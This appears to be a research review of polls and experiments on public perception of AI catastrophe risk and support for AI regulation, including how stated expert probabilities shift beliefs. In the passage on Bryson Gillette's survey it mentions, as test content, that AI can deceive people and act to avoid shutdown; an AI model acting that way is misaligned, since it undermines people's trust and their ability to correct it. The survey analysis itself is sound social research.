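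The questions about trade-offs are more informative. Four in five respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept a fifty-year delay. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. So about half the sample has a cutoff below 1%, which is stricter than the lowest in Jones's model, about 2%.

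If people really judge AI this way, about half of them would still be unwilling to run the risk after being told it is "only" 1%. But Noetel doesn't report any comparison between people who saw different numbers. Those who rejected a 1% risk might accept 0.1%, or they might reject any probability of something called "catastrophic". A researcher could test this by randomly giving people 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% in the same sentence. In the question about delay, waiting is also certain to remove nine tenths of the risk, which no actual law guarantees.

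### Sponsors and wording

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, calls the AI Policy Institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warns that other pollsters in this area, including Rethink Priorities, may have agendas. The AI Policy Institute was open about its advocacy when it started. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) describes the new institute's purpose as both understanding public opinion and advocating for responsible AI policies. This doesn't mean that the numbers are fake, since a sponsor can get most of the effect it wants by choosing the questions.

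The institute's 2026 survey asked about similar ideas in several wordings. The question that produced the 78% to 8% result described the standards as a way to prevent AI-made bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Support for federal oversight was lower in the other versions, with a low of 59% for national-security testing.

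An even bigger contrast concerns whether companies should hold off on more powerful systems until those systems are shown to be safe:

- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.
- 63% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, when the alternative was no regulation.
- 21% chose that ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

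The first proposal isn't identical to the ban, but a politician could quote either 82% or 21% as the share of voters who want to stop the race to superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern for local data centres. Support for an identically worded ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

Agree-or-disagree questions tend to give higher figures because some people agree with whatever they read. They can also combine two claims in one question. The institute asked whether the risk of losing control of AI "is serious *and* Congress should ensure it is addressed" (84% agreed). Respondents can't use this question to say that the risk is tiny but worth a law, or that it is large but Congress can't address it.

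What people read before a survey question can also affect their answers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the descriptions its respondents saw first. According to the description of superhuman AI, many researchers think the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, critics warn of "extreme risks", and supporters expect enormous benefits. The description isn't one-sided, but respondents answered just after reading about a possible intelligence explosion.

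Some gaps between polls are harder to explain. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of an FDA-like agency for AI and 41% opposed. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% opposed with very similar wording. Rethink Priorities also found 51% support for a pause, compared with 58–61% in YouGov polls. In one of those polls, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter calling for a pause, whereas Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had and added that others disagreed.

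Differences of 10 to 20 points between questions are two to four times the five-point effect that an experiment on stated probabilities might look for. Comparing polls from before and after a well-publicised forecast could not detect that effect unless the wording, sample and question order stayed the same.

Surveys from outside advocacy groups also find public support for AI regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, which found strong agreement in all of them that AI requires regulation. A 2023 telephone survey commissioned by the German government's press office found most people in favour of legal requirements.

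### Perceived risk and policy support in the same people

Several researchers have asked people both how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it. The most detailed figures come from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used answers from 1,099 US adults in mid-2023. It measured perceived risk by averaging each respondent's agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the other three were that AI may harm the respondent, people in the USA, and future generations. Two similar averages measured support for slowing AI development and support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on the data centres needed to train it and on sentient machines.

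Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and 0.64 with support for bans (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which are large correlations for survey answers. Some of the relationship could reflect age, politics or trust in AI companies, so Bullock and colleagues also ran regressions that hold such factors constant. These gave standardised coefficients of 0.49 and 0.59. This means that if two people are alike on all the other measures but 1.6 points apart in perceived risk, the more worried one scores, on average, about 0.8 points higher on slowing AI and about one point higher on bans.

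However, the extinction statement is only one of the four statements in the risk measure, and it had the lowest average agreement, at 3.9 compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. A respondent who put extinction at 5% would presumably disagree that it was "likely" but might still be very worried about it. So the coefficients describe general concern about AI harm and can't be read as the effect of a probability.

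Agreement also indicates fear on all four risk statements and support on all three statements about bans, so a person who tends to agree with most statements will appear both frightened and in favor of bans. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard test for this kind of problem and found no alarming sign, though they say the test isn't definitive.

Lundgren and Tallberg found the same pattern in their seven countries: people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity were more supportive of regulation. They also ran an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of made-up regulations with randomly varied features. Respondents favoured proposals meant to protect people's safety over proposals meant to promote innovation by 12 percentage points, and this preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. However, the experiment randomised the content of the regulations, not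 respondents' views of the risk.

In Germany, perceived risk seems to have mattered less. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the government-commissioned survey of 1,506 people with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others. The questions covered fears that AI would become uncontrollable, but support for legal requirements depended mainly on what people thought of the EU's planned AI rules. This link is unsurprising, since the two questions are so similar. Support was 93.4% among those who found the rules not strict enough, and even among those who found them too strict it was 72.9%. When almost everyone supports regulation in general, a reassuring forecast is unlikely to show an effect, so a researcher would need to ask about something more contentious.

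In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) had 400 US voters and 120 AI experts rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks separately. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, but the gap for impact was about twice the gap for likelihood (0.65 against 0.31 in the statistical model). Voters were also much keener to slow AI down. That would fit probability neglect, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and a slowdown might damage the experts' careers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report whether the individual voters who thought catastrophe more likely also wanted a slower pace.

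### From a correlation to the effect of a number

A coefficient like 0.59 shows how much lowering people's sense of the risk would lower their support for a ban only if perceived risk causes that support. Something else, such as a general dislike of AI, could easily cause both. If dislike had a correlation of 0.77 with perceived risk and 0.77 with support for slowing AI, it would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.6 between them (0.77 × 0.77), even if neither affected the other. Bullock and colleagues did control for trust in AI, which overlaps with dislike, but trust in chatbots and robots won't capture all of it. Support for regulation could also raise perceived risk, if people who distrust big companies first decide that they want AI firms reined in and then agree that AI is dangerous.

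Knowledge of AI may also influence both how people see the risk and what regulation they want. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers, and high scorers also wanted stricter regulation. But respondents earned credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, so the test may have partly measured concern about AI. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development, with 46% in favour.

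Even if the coefficient were entirely causal, a low forecast would still have to change how risky people feel AI is, and reading one number has less effect on that than whatever made some people worried and others optimistic. If the forecast lowered perceived risk by a fifth of a standard deviation (about a third of a point on the seven-point scale), support for bans would fall by 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.12 standard deviations. Where 65% of people favour a ban, that is about four percentage points, and a researcher would need about 2,300 people in each arm to have a good chance of detecting it. The fifth of a standard deviation is only a guess, and finding the real value requires giving people a forecast and measuring what they believe afterwards.

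## Experiments that tell people what experts forecast

Few researchers have tested how far showing people a forecast about AI changes their sense of the risk. None appears to have randomised a numerical probability of AI catastrophe and then asked about concern or regulation. Of the nearest studies, one gave people an expert figure for extinction but included no policy questions, another randomly showed people a low or a high figure, but for job losses, and the only one with policy questions varied a date instead of a probability.

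### An expert figure for extinction

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four 2024 polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants said how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the probability question again. AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking.

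The median first answer was 11% and the mean was 24%. In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer after reading, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect, because if the roughly 175 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

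One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising probabilities, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Some individual answers are hard to make sense of. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their probability of doom from 26% to 0%.

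The answer format affected answers here too, though far less than in the "1 in X" survey. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers most often, both up and down, probably because it's hard to land on the same spot twice. People with buttons gave lower first answers, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. AI Impacts scored each range at roughly its geometric mean, which is 11.2% for the 5–25% button. The overall median of 11% may partly reflect this scoring.

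In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, answers rose on balance. People in different rounds may have differed in other ways, and the counterarguments always came last, so part of their influence could be due to the order. But a split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be chance. A news story that follows a warning with a rebuttal could well leave readers less worried than before they read it, even if they find the warning fairly persuasive.

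### Did people move towards the experts' 5%?

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven at raising probabilities. It said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. A commenter on AI Impacts' post suggested that this example lowered participants' estimates because most had started above 5%.

The averaging rule gives the same prediction. If everyone moved their estimate 30% of the way to 5%, the median would fall from 11% to 9.2% and the mean from 24% to 18.3%. Even if they moved only 7% of the way, the mean would fall by 1.3 points, enough to cancel the average rise that the arguments produced.

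The commenter also suspected that people's first answers overstated their beliefs, since the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If so, some of the people who lowered their answers to 5% may have been correcting a careless answer rather than becoming less concerned about AI.

Chance could also explain why expert opinion came last. With 500 people spread over eleven arguments, only about 45 read each one. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change for a group of 45 would have a margin of error of about three points either way, more than twice the average rise in the whole poll. If all eleven arguments were equally ineffective, expert opinion would have had a one-in-eleven chance of coming last.

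The fair comparison is between people who started with similar estimates and read different arguments, but with three answer formats, each combination of argument and format had only about 15 people. Checking whether estimates above 5% fell and those below it rose wouldn't be enough. People who give an unusually high number on a whim tend to give a lower one the second time, whatever they read in between, so the same pattern should appear among those who read about music. The commenter's explanation is the most plausible, but testing it properly would take a new experiment that keeps the paragraph and changes "5%" to "20%" or removes the number.

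Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, told IT Brew (2024) that its 5% figure was "totally bad news". If the explanation is right, the same figure can reassure the many members of the public who would have named a higher number themselves.

Higher figures have since reached a wider audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares a one-in-10 risk from AI to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. According to Axios, people outside the labs increasingly hear such warnings as a safety alarm. Someone who would already have put the risk at 11% learns almost nothing from a figure of 10%, so any alarm they feel must come from the comparison with aircraft.

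### A low and a high figure for job losses

In May and June 2024, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, surveyed full-time workers aged 20 to 59 in the US and Japan. One randomly chosen group read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and another read the same sentence with 47% in place of 14%. Before and after reading it, people said what share of jobs they expected AI to replace within one, five and ten years. The analysis covers 2,399 workers in the US and 1,726 in Japan.

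Only the number differed between the groups, so any gap in their later answers should come from the 33-point difference between 14% and 47%. Dividing that gap by 33 gives the average learning rate, which is λ in the simple model of learning. Aoki and colleagues estimated λ with a regression that controlled for people's first answers.

| Forecast horizon | Learning rate, Japan | Gap in beliefs, Japan | Learning rate, US | Gap in beliefs, US |
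|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 1.0 points | 2% | 0.7 points |
| 5 years | 7% | 2.3 points | 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10 years | 11% | 3.6 points | 7% | 2.3 points |

These rates are far below the 30% or more usual in experiments on advice. One reason may be that the sentence gave no source or date. People who took it as a long-range forecast had little reason to change their expectations for next year. That would also explain why the rates are higher for longer horizons.

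Most of the average changes come from a minority of people. On the ten-year question, 59% of the Japanese workers and 46% of the Americans gave the same answer twice, similar to the 65% in AI Impacts' main poll. On the one-year question, about one in ten Japanese workers and one in five Americans moved away from the figure they had read. People therefore responded differently to the forecasts, rather than all moving slightly towards them. If a low p(doom) lowers support for regulation, it may do so by changing a few people's minds a lot.

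The "low" figure of 14% was above the median worker's first answer for one year ahead (10%) but well below the median for ten years ahead (30%). In Japan, 9.1% of workers who read the 14% figure raised their one-year estimate, compared with 15.3% of those who read the 47% figure.

The regression also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Among Americans in the same group, those who started ten points higher on the ten-year question lowered their answers by 1.9 points more, on average. The influence of the stated figure accounts for only 0.7 of those points. The other 1.2 occurred whichever figure people read, presumably because some high first answers were partly noise. In AI Impacts' poll, nobody saw a different expert figure, so one could easily attribute the whole change to the 5% figure.

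If beliefs about catastrophe respond as weakly as the Americans' ten-year beliefs about jobs, someone who started at 15%, the median in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, would lower their estimate only to 14% after reading a figure of 1%. If each one-point fall in the estimate reduced support for a regulation by 0.6 points, support would drop from 70% to about 69.4%. An experiment would need roughly 90,000 people in each arm to detect that drop.

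People may be less confident in their beliefs about extinction than in their beliefs about work, though. Among Americans who weren't confident in their answers, the ten-year learning rate was 15%, compared with about 5% among those who were. At 15%, the same reader's estimate would fall to 12.9%, which is still only half the fall that a learning rate of 30% implies.

Aoki and colleagues asked about inflation, investment, wages and using AI at work, but they list no questions about policy. A third group read unrelated facts about astronomy, but the paper leaves this group out of the analysis, so the separate effects of the low and high figures are unknown.

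One result suggests that a number can affect what people want to do without much changing the beliefs they report. In Japan, 75% of the group that read the high figure wanted to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of the group that read the low one. Aoki and colleagues attribute this to changed beliefs and estimate that each extra point on the one-year question raised the share wanting to use AI by 4.9 points. But reading the high figure instead of the low one raised answers to that question by only about one point. Expecting AI to replace 11% of jobs instead of 10% seems too small a change to make five more people in every hundred want to use it. More likely, reading "47%" made AI seem more capable or more urgent. In the US, the share was 63% in both groups, so the effect may not be general.

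Similarly, a low p(doom) could make the whole subject seem unimportant to readers without changing the probability they report.

### A forecast for 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and that it could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The control group read no timeline. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

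Menon and Zhang had expected the opposite. They drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so a threat two years away should feel more real than one 36 years away. When they pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

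The forecast dates may have had no effect on policy views because they hardly changed what people believed. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that respondents' views on when jobs would disappear did not meaningfully change. If respondents didn't accept the forecast, the experiment can't show how accepting it would affect the policies they want.

The study could also have missed effects large enough to matter here. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each. If half the respondents favoured a policy, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups would extend about 5.6 percentage points either side of the estimate, though adjusting for respondents' characteristics could narrow this somewhat. An estimate of zero would therefore be compatible with a five-point rise or fall in support for limiting automation, the listed policy most similar to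 AI regulation.

UC Merced reports the surprising result that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, possibly because respondents found it more credible than a claim that AI was about to take over. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* says that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one, but that doesn't follow from UC Merced's result. If the 2060 forecast had raised worry by six points over the control group and the 2026 forecast by four, only the former would count as significant with a margin of 5.6 points, but the two-point difference between them could easily be chance.

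People who read the 2060 forecast were more worried than those who read no forecast, even though it was the mildest of the three. A forecast of 2060 is roughly the timeline equivalent of a low p(doom), so reading about a 1% chance of extinction could also make people more worried, and many readers may find 1% easier to believe than 50%. The analogy is loose, however, because all three dates implied that transformative AI would arrive, whereas a probability of 1% implies that the catastrophe very probably won't happen.

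### Messages about expert agreement

Some messages tell people how many experts agree with a claim instead of giving a forecast. Climate campaigners often use these consensus messages, typically stating that about 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes the theory behind them, the gateway belief model. In this theory, people tend to underestimate how much scientists agree, and the message corrects this. Using the rule of thumb that whatever most experts agree on is probably correct, they then become more convinced that climate change is happening and more worried about it, which in turn raises their support for public action.

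Each link passes on only part of the effect, so the total can be small even when the first link is strong. If *a* is the message's effect on perceived consensus, *b* the effect of perceived consensus on belief, and *c* the effect of belief on support, all in standard deviations, then

$$\text{effect on support through belief} = a \times b \times c.$$

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports the largest test, an experiment with 10,527 people. The standard message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but it strengthened beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly raise support for public action. If the message works only through perceived consensus, *b* is between about 0.13 and 0.21. If *c* is 0.5, the product is a rise in support of 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations,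 or about two percentage points. That is close to the margin of error for a study of this size split into three groups, so the study could find no effect on support even if the model is correct.

It could also be wrong about the later links. Researchers can randomise a message but not what people then believe about scientists, so estimates of *b* and *c* often rest on correlations, which can mislead. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that people who thought doctors and scientists agreed about vaccines were much more likely to support vaccination. But when a message raised perceived consensus by around 10 percentage points, the researchers found no causal evidence that support rose with it. Perhaps people who already liked vaccines assumed that the experts did too.

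The same caution applies to the tests of the model on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus led people to perceive more agreement among scientists, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about socially beneficial AI and more hope. Through these beliefs and hope, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. Because these effects are indirect, they depend on the links that the vaccination study failed to confirm.

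The strength of each path also depended on "collective scientific efficacy", the belief that scientists can work together effectively. The path through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted this, and the path through hope among people who accepted it.

These experiments measured support for research on useful AI, and people who want more AI research don't necessarily want less regulation. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, more adults expected AI to do good than harm, but a large majority still wanted an agency to regulate it. The experiments do make it plausible that telling people what AI experts agree on can change how they feel about the technology.

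### "Experts think it unlikely" and "experts disagree"

If the gateway model holds for AI risk, telling people that most experts consider catastrophe unlikely should slightly reduce perceived risk. Going by the top of the range for climate beliefs, the reduction would be roughly 0.10 standard deviations. That would lower support for bans by 0.06 standard deviations if Bullock and colleagues' coefficient of 0.59 were entirely causal. Where 65% of people favour a ban, support would fall by just under three percentage points, and a study would need about 4,600 people in each arm to detect the change. The earlier guess of a fifth of a standard deviation therefore looks optimistic for a single short message.

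The effect could be larger for AI, because the climate messages worked better on people who had rarely heard them, and far fewer people have heard how AI researchers rate the risk of extinction. It could also be smaller, because AI researchers don't agree on a probability the way climate scientists agree on the cause of warming.

A writer who wanted a consensus message about AI would have to choose a dividing line, and the choice decides how the message sounds. Grace and colleagues found that between 41.2% and 51.4% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%. With the wording that gave 41.2%, both of these sentences are true:

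- Almost six in ten AI researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or less.
- More than four in ten AI researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%.

An experimenter could randomly assign people to read one of the two sentences without misleading anybody. If the six-in-ten version produced less support for regulation, the cause would be the presentation rather than the information, because both sentences describe the same answers. The study would also be much easier to defend ethically than one that showed people different forecasts and concealed the disagreement between them.

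Journalists more often report that experts disagree, which the climate research suggests lowers support for action. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments by researchers at Cambridge and Oxford in which brief exposure to misinformation led people to perceive less consensus. This tended to weaken their belief in human-caused climate change and their support for action, the reverse of the gateway model's usual account, in which perceiving more consensus strengthens both.

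Doubt about whether humans cause warming is a reason to think that cutting emissions might be pointless, whereas an honest report of disagreement about AI can either raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk. If one group of forecasters puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.12%, a reader who trusts both equally should arrive at about 10%. That is a warning to someone who thought experts agreed the risk was negligible, and a reassurance to someone who thought they agreed it was high. A reader could also conclude, more crudely, that nobody knows and so there is nothing to act on yet. That is the reaction a regulator should worry about, and no experiment on AI seems to have measured how common it is.

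The disagreement also looks deeper on some questions than on others. The two groups behind those figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, were much closer on whether AI will severely harm humanity in the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The median forecast was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. A journalist could use the same study to report either agreement or disagreement.

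Readers may also want to know who disagrees. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. An article that included this fact might make the sceptical experts less reassuring. (A sceptic could answer that the people who study AI safety chose the subject because they were already worried.)

### What readers think of the experts

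Consensus messages can also change how people see the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), which reports a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people who hear about a climate consensus draw conclusions about climate scientists' traits as well as about the climate. The conclusions about AI researchers could be less flattering. A reader who learns that AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% might wonder why they keep building AI. That could lower trust in the 5% while raising support for regulation. The averaging rule would not capture this connection because it treats trust only as a weight on the number.

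*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. People with that view may discount a low forecast from the AI industry as self-serving but take a high one seriously, since a company gains little by calling its own product dangerous. An experiment could test this by showing each participant a forecast of either 1% or 20%, attributed to either AI company scientists or independent forecasters.

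The same study found that political ideology predicted views of AI science much less strongly than views of climate science, so expert messages about AI may face less partisan resistance for now.

### Telling people what experts want

A message can report which policy experts favour without giving a probability. YouGov tested something like this in April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some AI development. It split respondents into three groups and gave each a different version of a question about the pause. Support for a pause was 58% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the letter, and 60% when it mentioned both supporters and opponents.

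This poll comes closer to the missing experiment than most of the studies above because it varied what people read about expert opinion and then measured their support for an AI policy. The effect was at most three points, which could easily be chance in a poll of ordinary size. Mentioning opponents as well as supporters made almost no difference, so there's no sign that disagreement reduces support. But many respondents may already have heard about the letter, and none of the three versions gave a probability.

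Experts' policy views would now make a stronger message. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. An article could truthfully pair this with the 2023 median of 5%. Readers who would have found 5% reassuring might then notice that many people in the field consider the risk high enough to slow their own work. If so, the low figure would reduce support only when a writer leaves out what the experts conclude from it. Researchers could easily test this by randomly adding the survey result to a passage that gives the 5% figure.

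### Trials under way

Researchers have registered several trials on AI and policy since late 2025, mostly about economic effects. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to test whether economic literacy affects people's views on AI, jobs and inequality. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, do ask about government regulation of AI, with a planned sample of 3,500 to 4,000 people, many of them in low- and middle-income countries. Participants either read one of six short texts, on subjects such as job losses, privacy, bias and geopolitics, or join a control group. The trial could show which subjects make people want regulation, but none of the texts concerns extinction, and no two groups see different odds of the same event.

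*Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) is a registered climate experiment on a representative US sample. It is about people's long-term expectations for society and how they perceive scientific projections, and is due to end in January 2027.

*Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (Okubo and Wagner, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, has the most useful design feature for a study of p(doom). Okubo and Wagner use a Japanese panel whose members answered questions in earlier waves, so they know people's views from before the experiment. In early 2027 they will ask the belief and policy questions again without repeating the information. If the groups still differ then, anchoring is an unlikely explanation.

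## Experiments that warn of AI catastrophe without varying a number

Researchers have tested general warnings of AI catastrophe more often than any particular figure. Those experiments show whether reading about catastrophe changes people's concern and policy support at all, which puts a rough limit on how much a number in the text could matter. They can't show the effect of changing "20%" to "1%". In the earlier example, a warning with no number raised support from 60% to 70%, and a low figure could cancel some or all of those ten points. To push support below 60%, the figure would have to reassure people about a danger that worried them before they read anything.

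### Headlines about extinction

The largest of these studies, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as some critics fear. It consisted of three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

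Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned one group to read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

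The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point and everyone else staying the same. When the third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the scale's length, compared with 6% on the shorter scale. After correction for the number of tests, the effect on the longer scale could have been due to chance.

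The "capability" measure also differs from a probability estimate. Respondents said how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person can think AI capable of wiping out humanity while putting the chance that it will at one in a thousand. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the question mixed up likelihood and impact, and in later rounds they asked about the two separately. But all the effects they report on existential risk are effects on the capability measure.

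The extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of 10, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the estimated rise of 0.11 was not distinguishable from zero. Respondents rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

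If worry about extinction can rise without reducing worry about misinformation or jobs, it can probably also fall without reducing those worries. Someone who stops fearing extinction after reading a low p(doom) would still have the reasons most people already seem to have for supporting regulation.

The effect of 0.28 points is about 0.23 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 1.2, as it often is on a five-point scale. That's close to the fifth of a standard deviation guessed earlier for the effect of a low forecast, but it took five alarming headlines to produce. Support for bans would rise by about five percentage points from 65% if Bullock and colleagues' coefficient of 0.59 were entirely causal and capability ratings worked like their measure of perceived risk. Changing one number in one headline would presumably have a much smaller effect.

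An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested only a single sentence, which ended with the warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but the pictures made no difference. A news story that quotes somebody's p(doom) gives readers roughly a sentence of warning, so this effect of about three points may be a more realistic guide than the effect of five headlines. The question was about developing AI, though, and many people want AI both developed and regulated.

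### News items that called for a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports much larger changes in surveys from April 2023. The Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of extinction risk, picked seven news articles and videos about the dangers of AI. For each one, it ran a separate survey of 50 Americans, asking the same questions before and after they read or watched it.

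On average, the share who said AI labs should pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the US government to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. People also became more likely to say they would vote in a referendum on a pause. After the CNN item and one of the two Time articles, the average answer to that question rose by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

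In a companion post, the Existential Risk Observatory also reports how each item affected participants' percentage estimates of the chance of extinction by AI and their levels of concern.

| News item | Rise in mean extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
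| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response | About 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on an AI "godfather" | About 4 | 0.9 |

The two columns don't match very well. The Fox News video raised extinction estimates about twice as much as the Barten and Yampolskiy article but raised concern only about half as much. Concern may depend on more than probability, as the theory of probability neglect implies. The mismatch could also be due to small samples, because in a group of 50, a few people who jump from 5% to 90% can raise the mean by several points. The Observatory suspects something like this happened with the Fox News and CNN items, where the median moved much less than the mean.

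The Fox News headline nearly states a low forecast in words, quoting an AI "godfather" who says that AI wiping out humanity is "not inconceivable". Taken literally, that rules out only a probability of about zero, yet both estimates and concern rose after people read the article. This fits the idea that a small chance can alarm someone who hadn't considered the danger. The article was the exception to the general rise in support for a pause, as the share answering "yes" fell after people read it.

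None of these surveys had a control group, so some of the change may come from people giving the answers they thought the researcher wanted. The sample, which came from the survey site Prolific, was also unusual. A commenter on the Observatory's post pointed out that Prolific users are more liberal and educated than the country as a whole, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

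Several of the items recommended a response to the danger as well as describing it, which makes it harder to link belief to policy support. Support for a lab pause afterwards was highest (54%) in the CNN and CNBC surveys, whose items argued for a pause. Viewers may have adopted the experts' recommendation without thinking much about the chance of extinction. If so, support might have been about the same if the expert had given a low p(doom) but still asked for a pause.

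### How many people already have the danger in mind

The same warning should have less effect on people who have heard it before. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked about 300 American adults at a time to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, from 2026.

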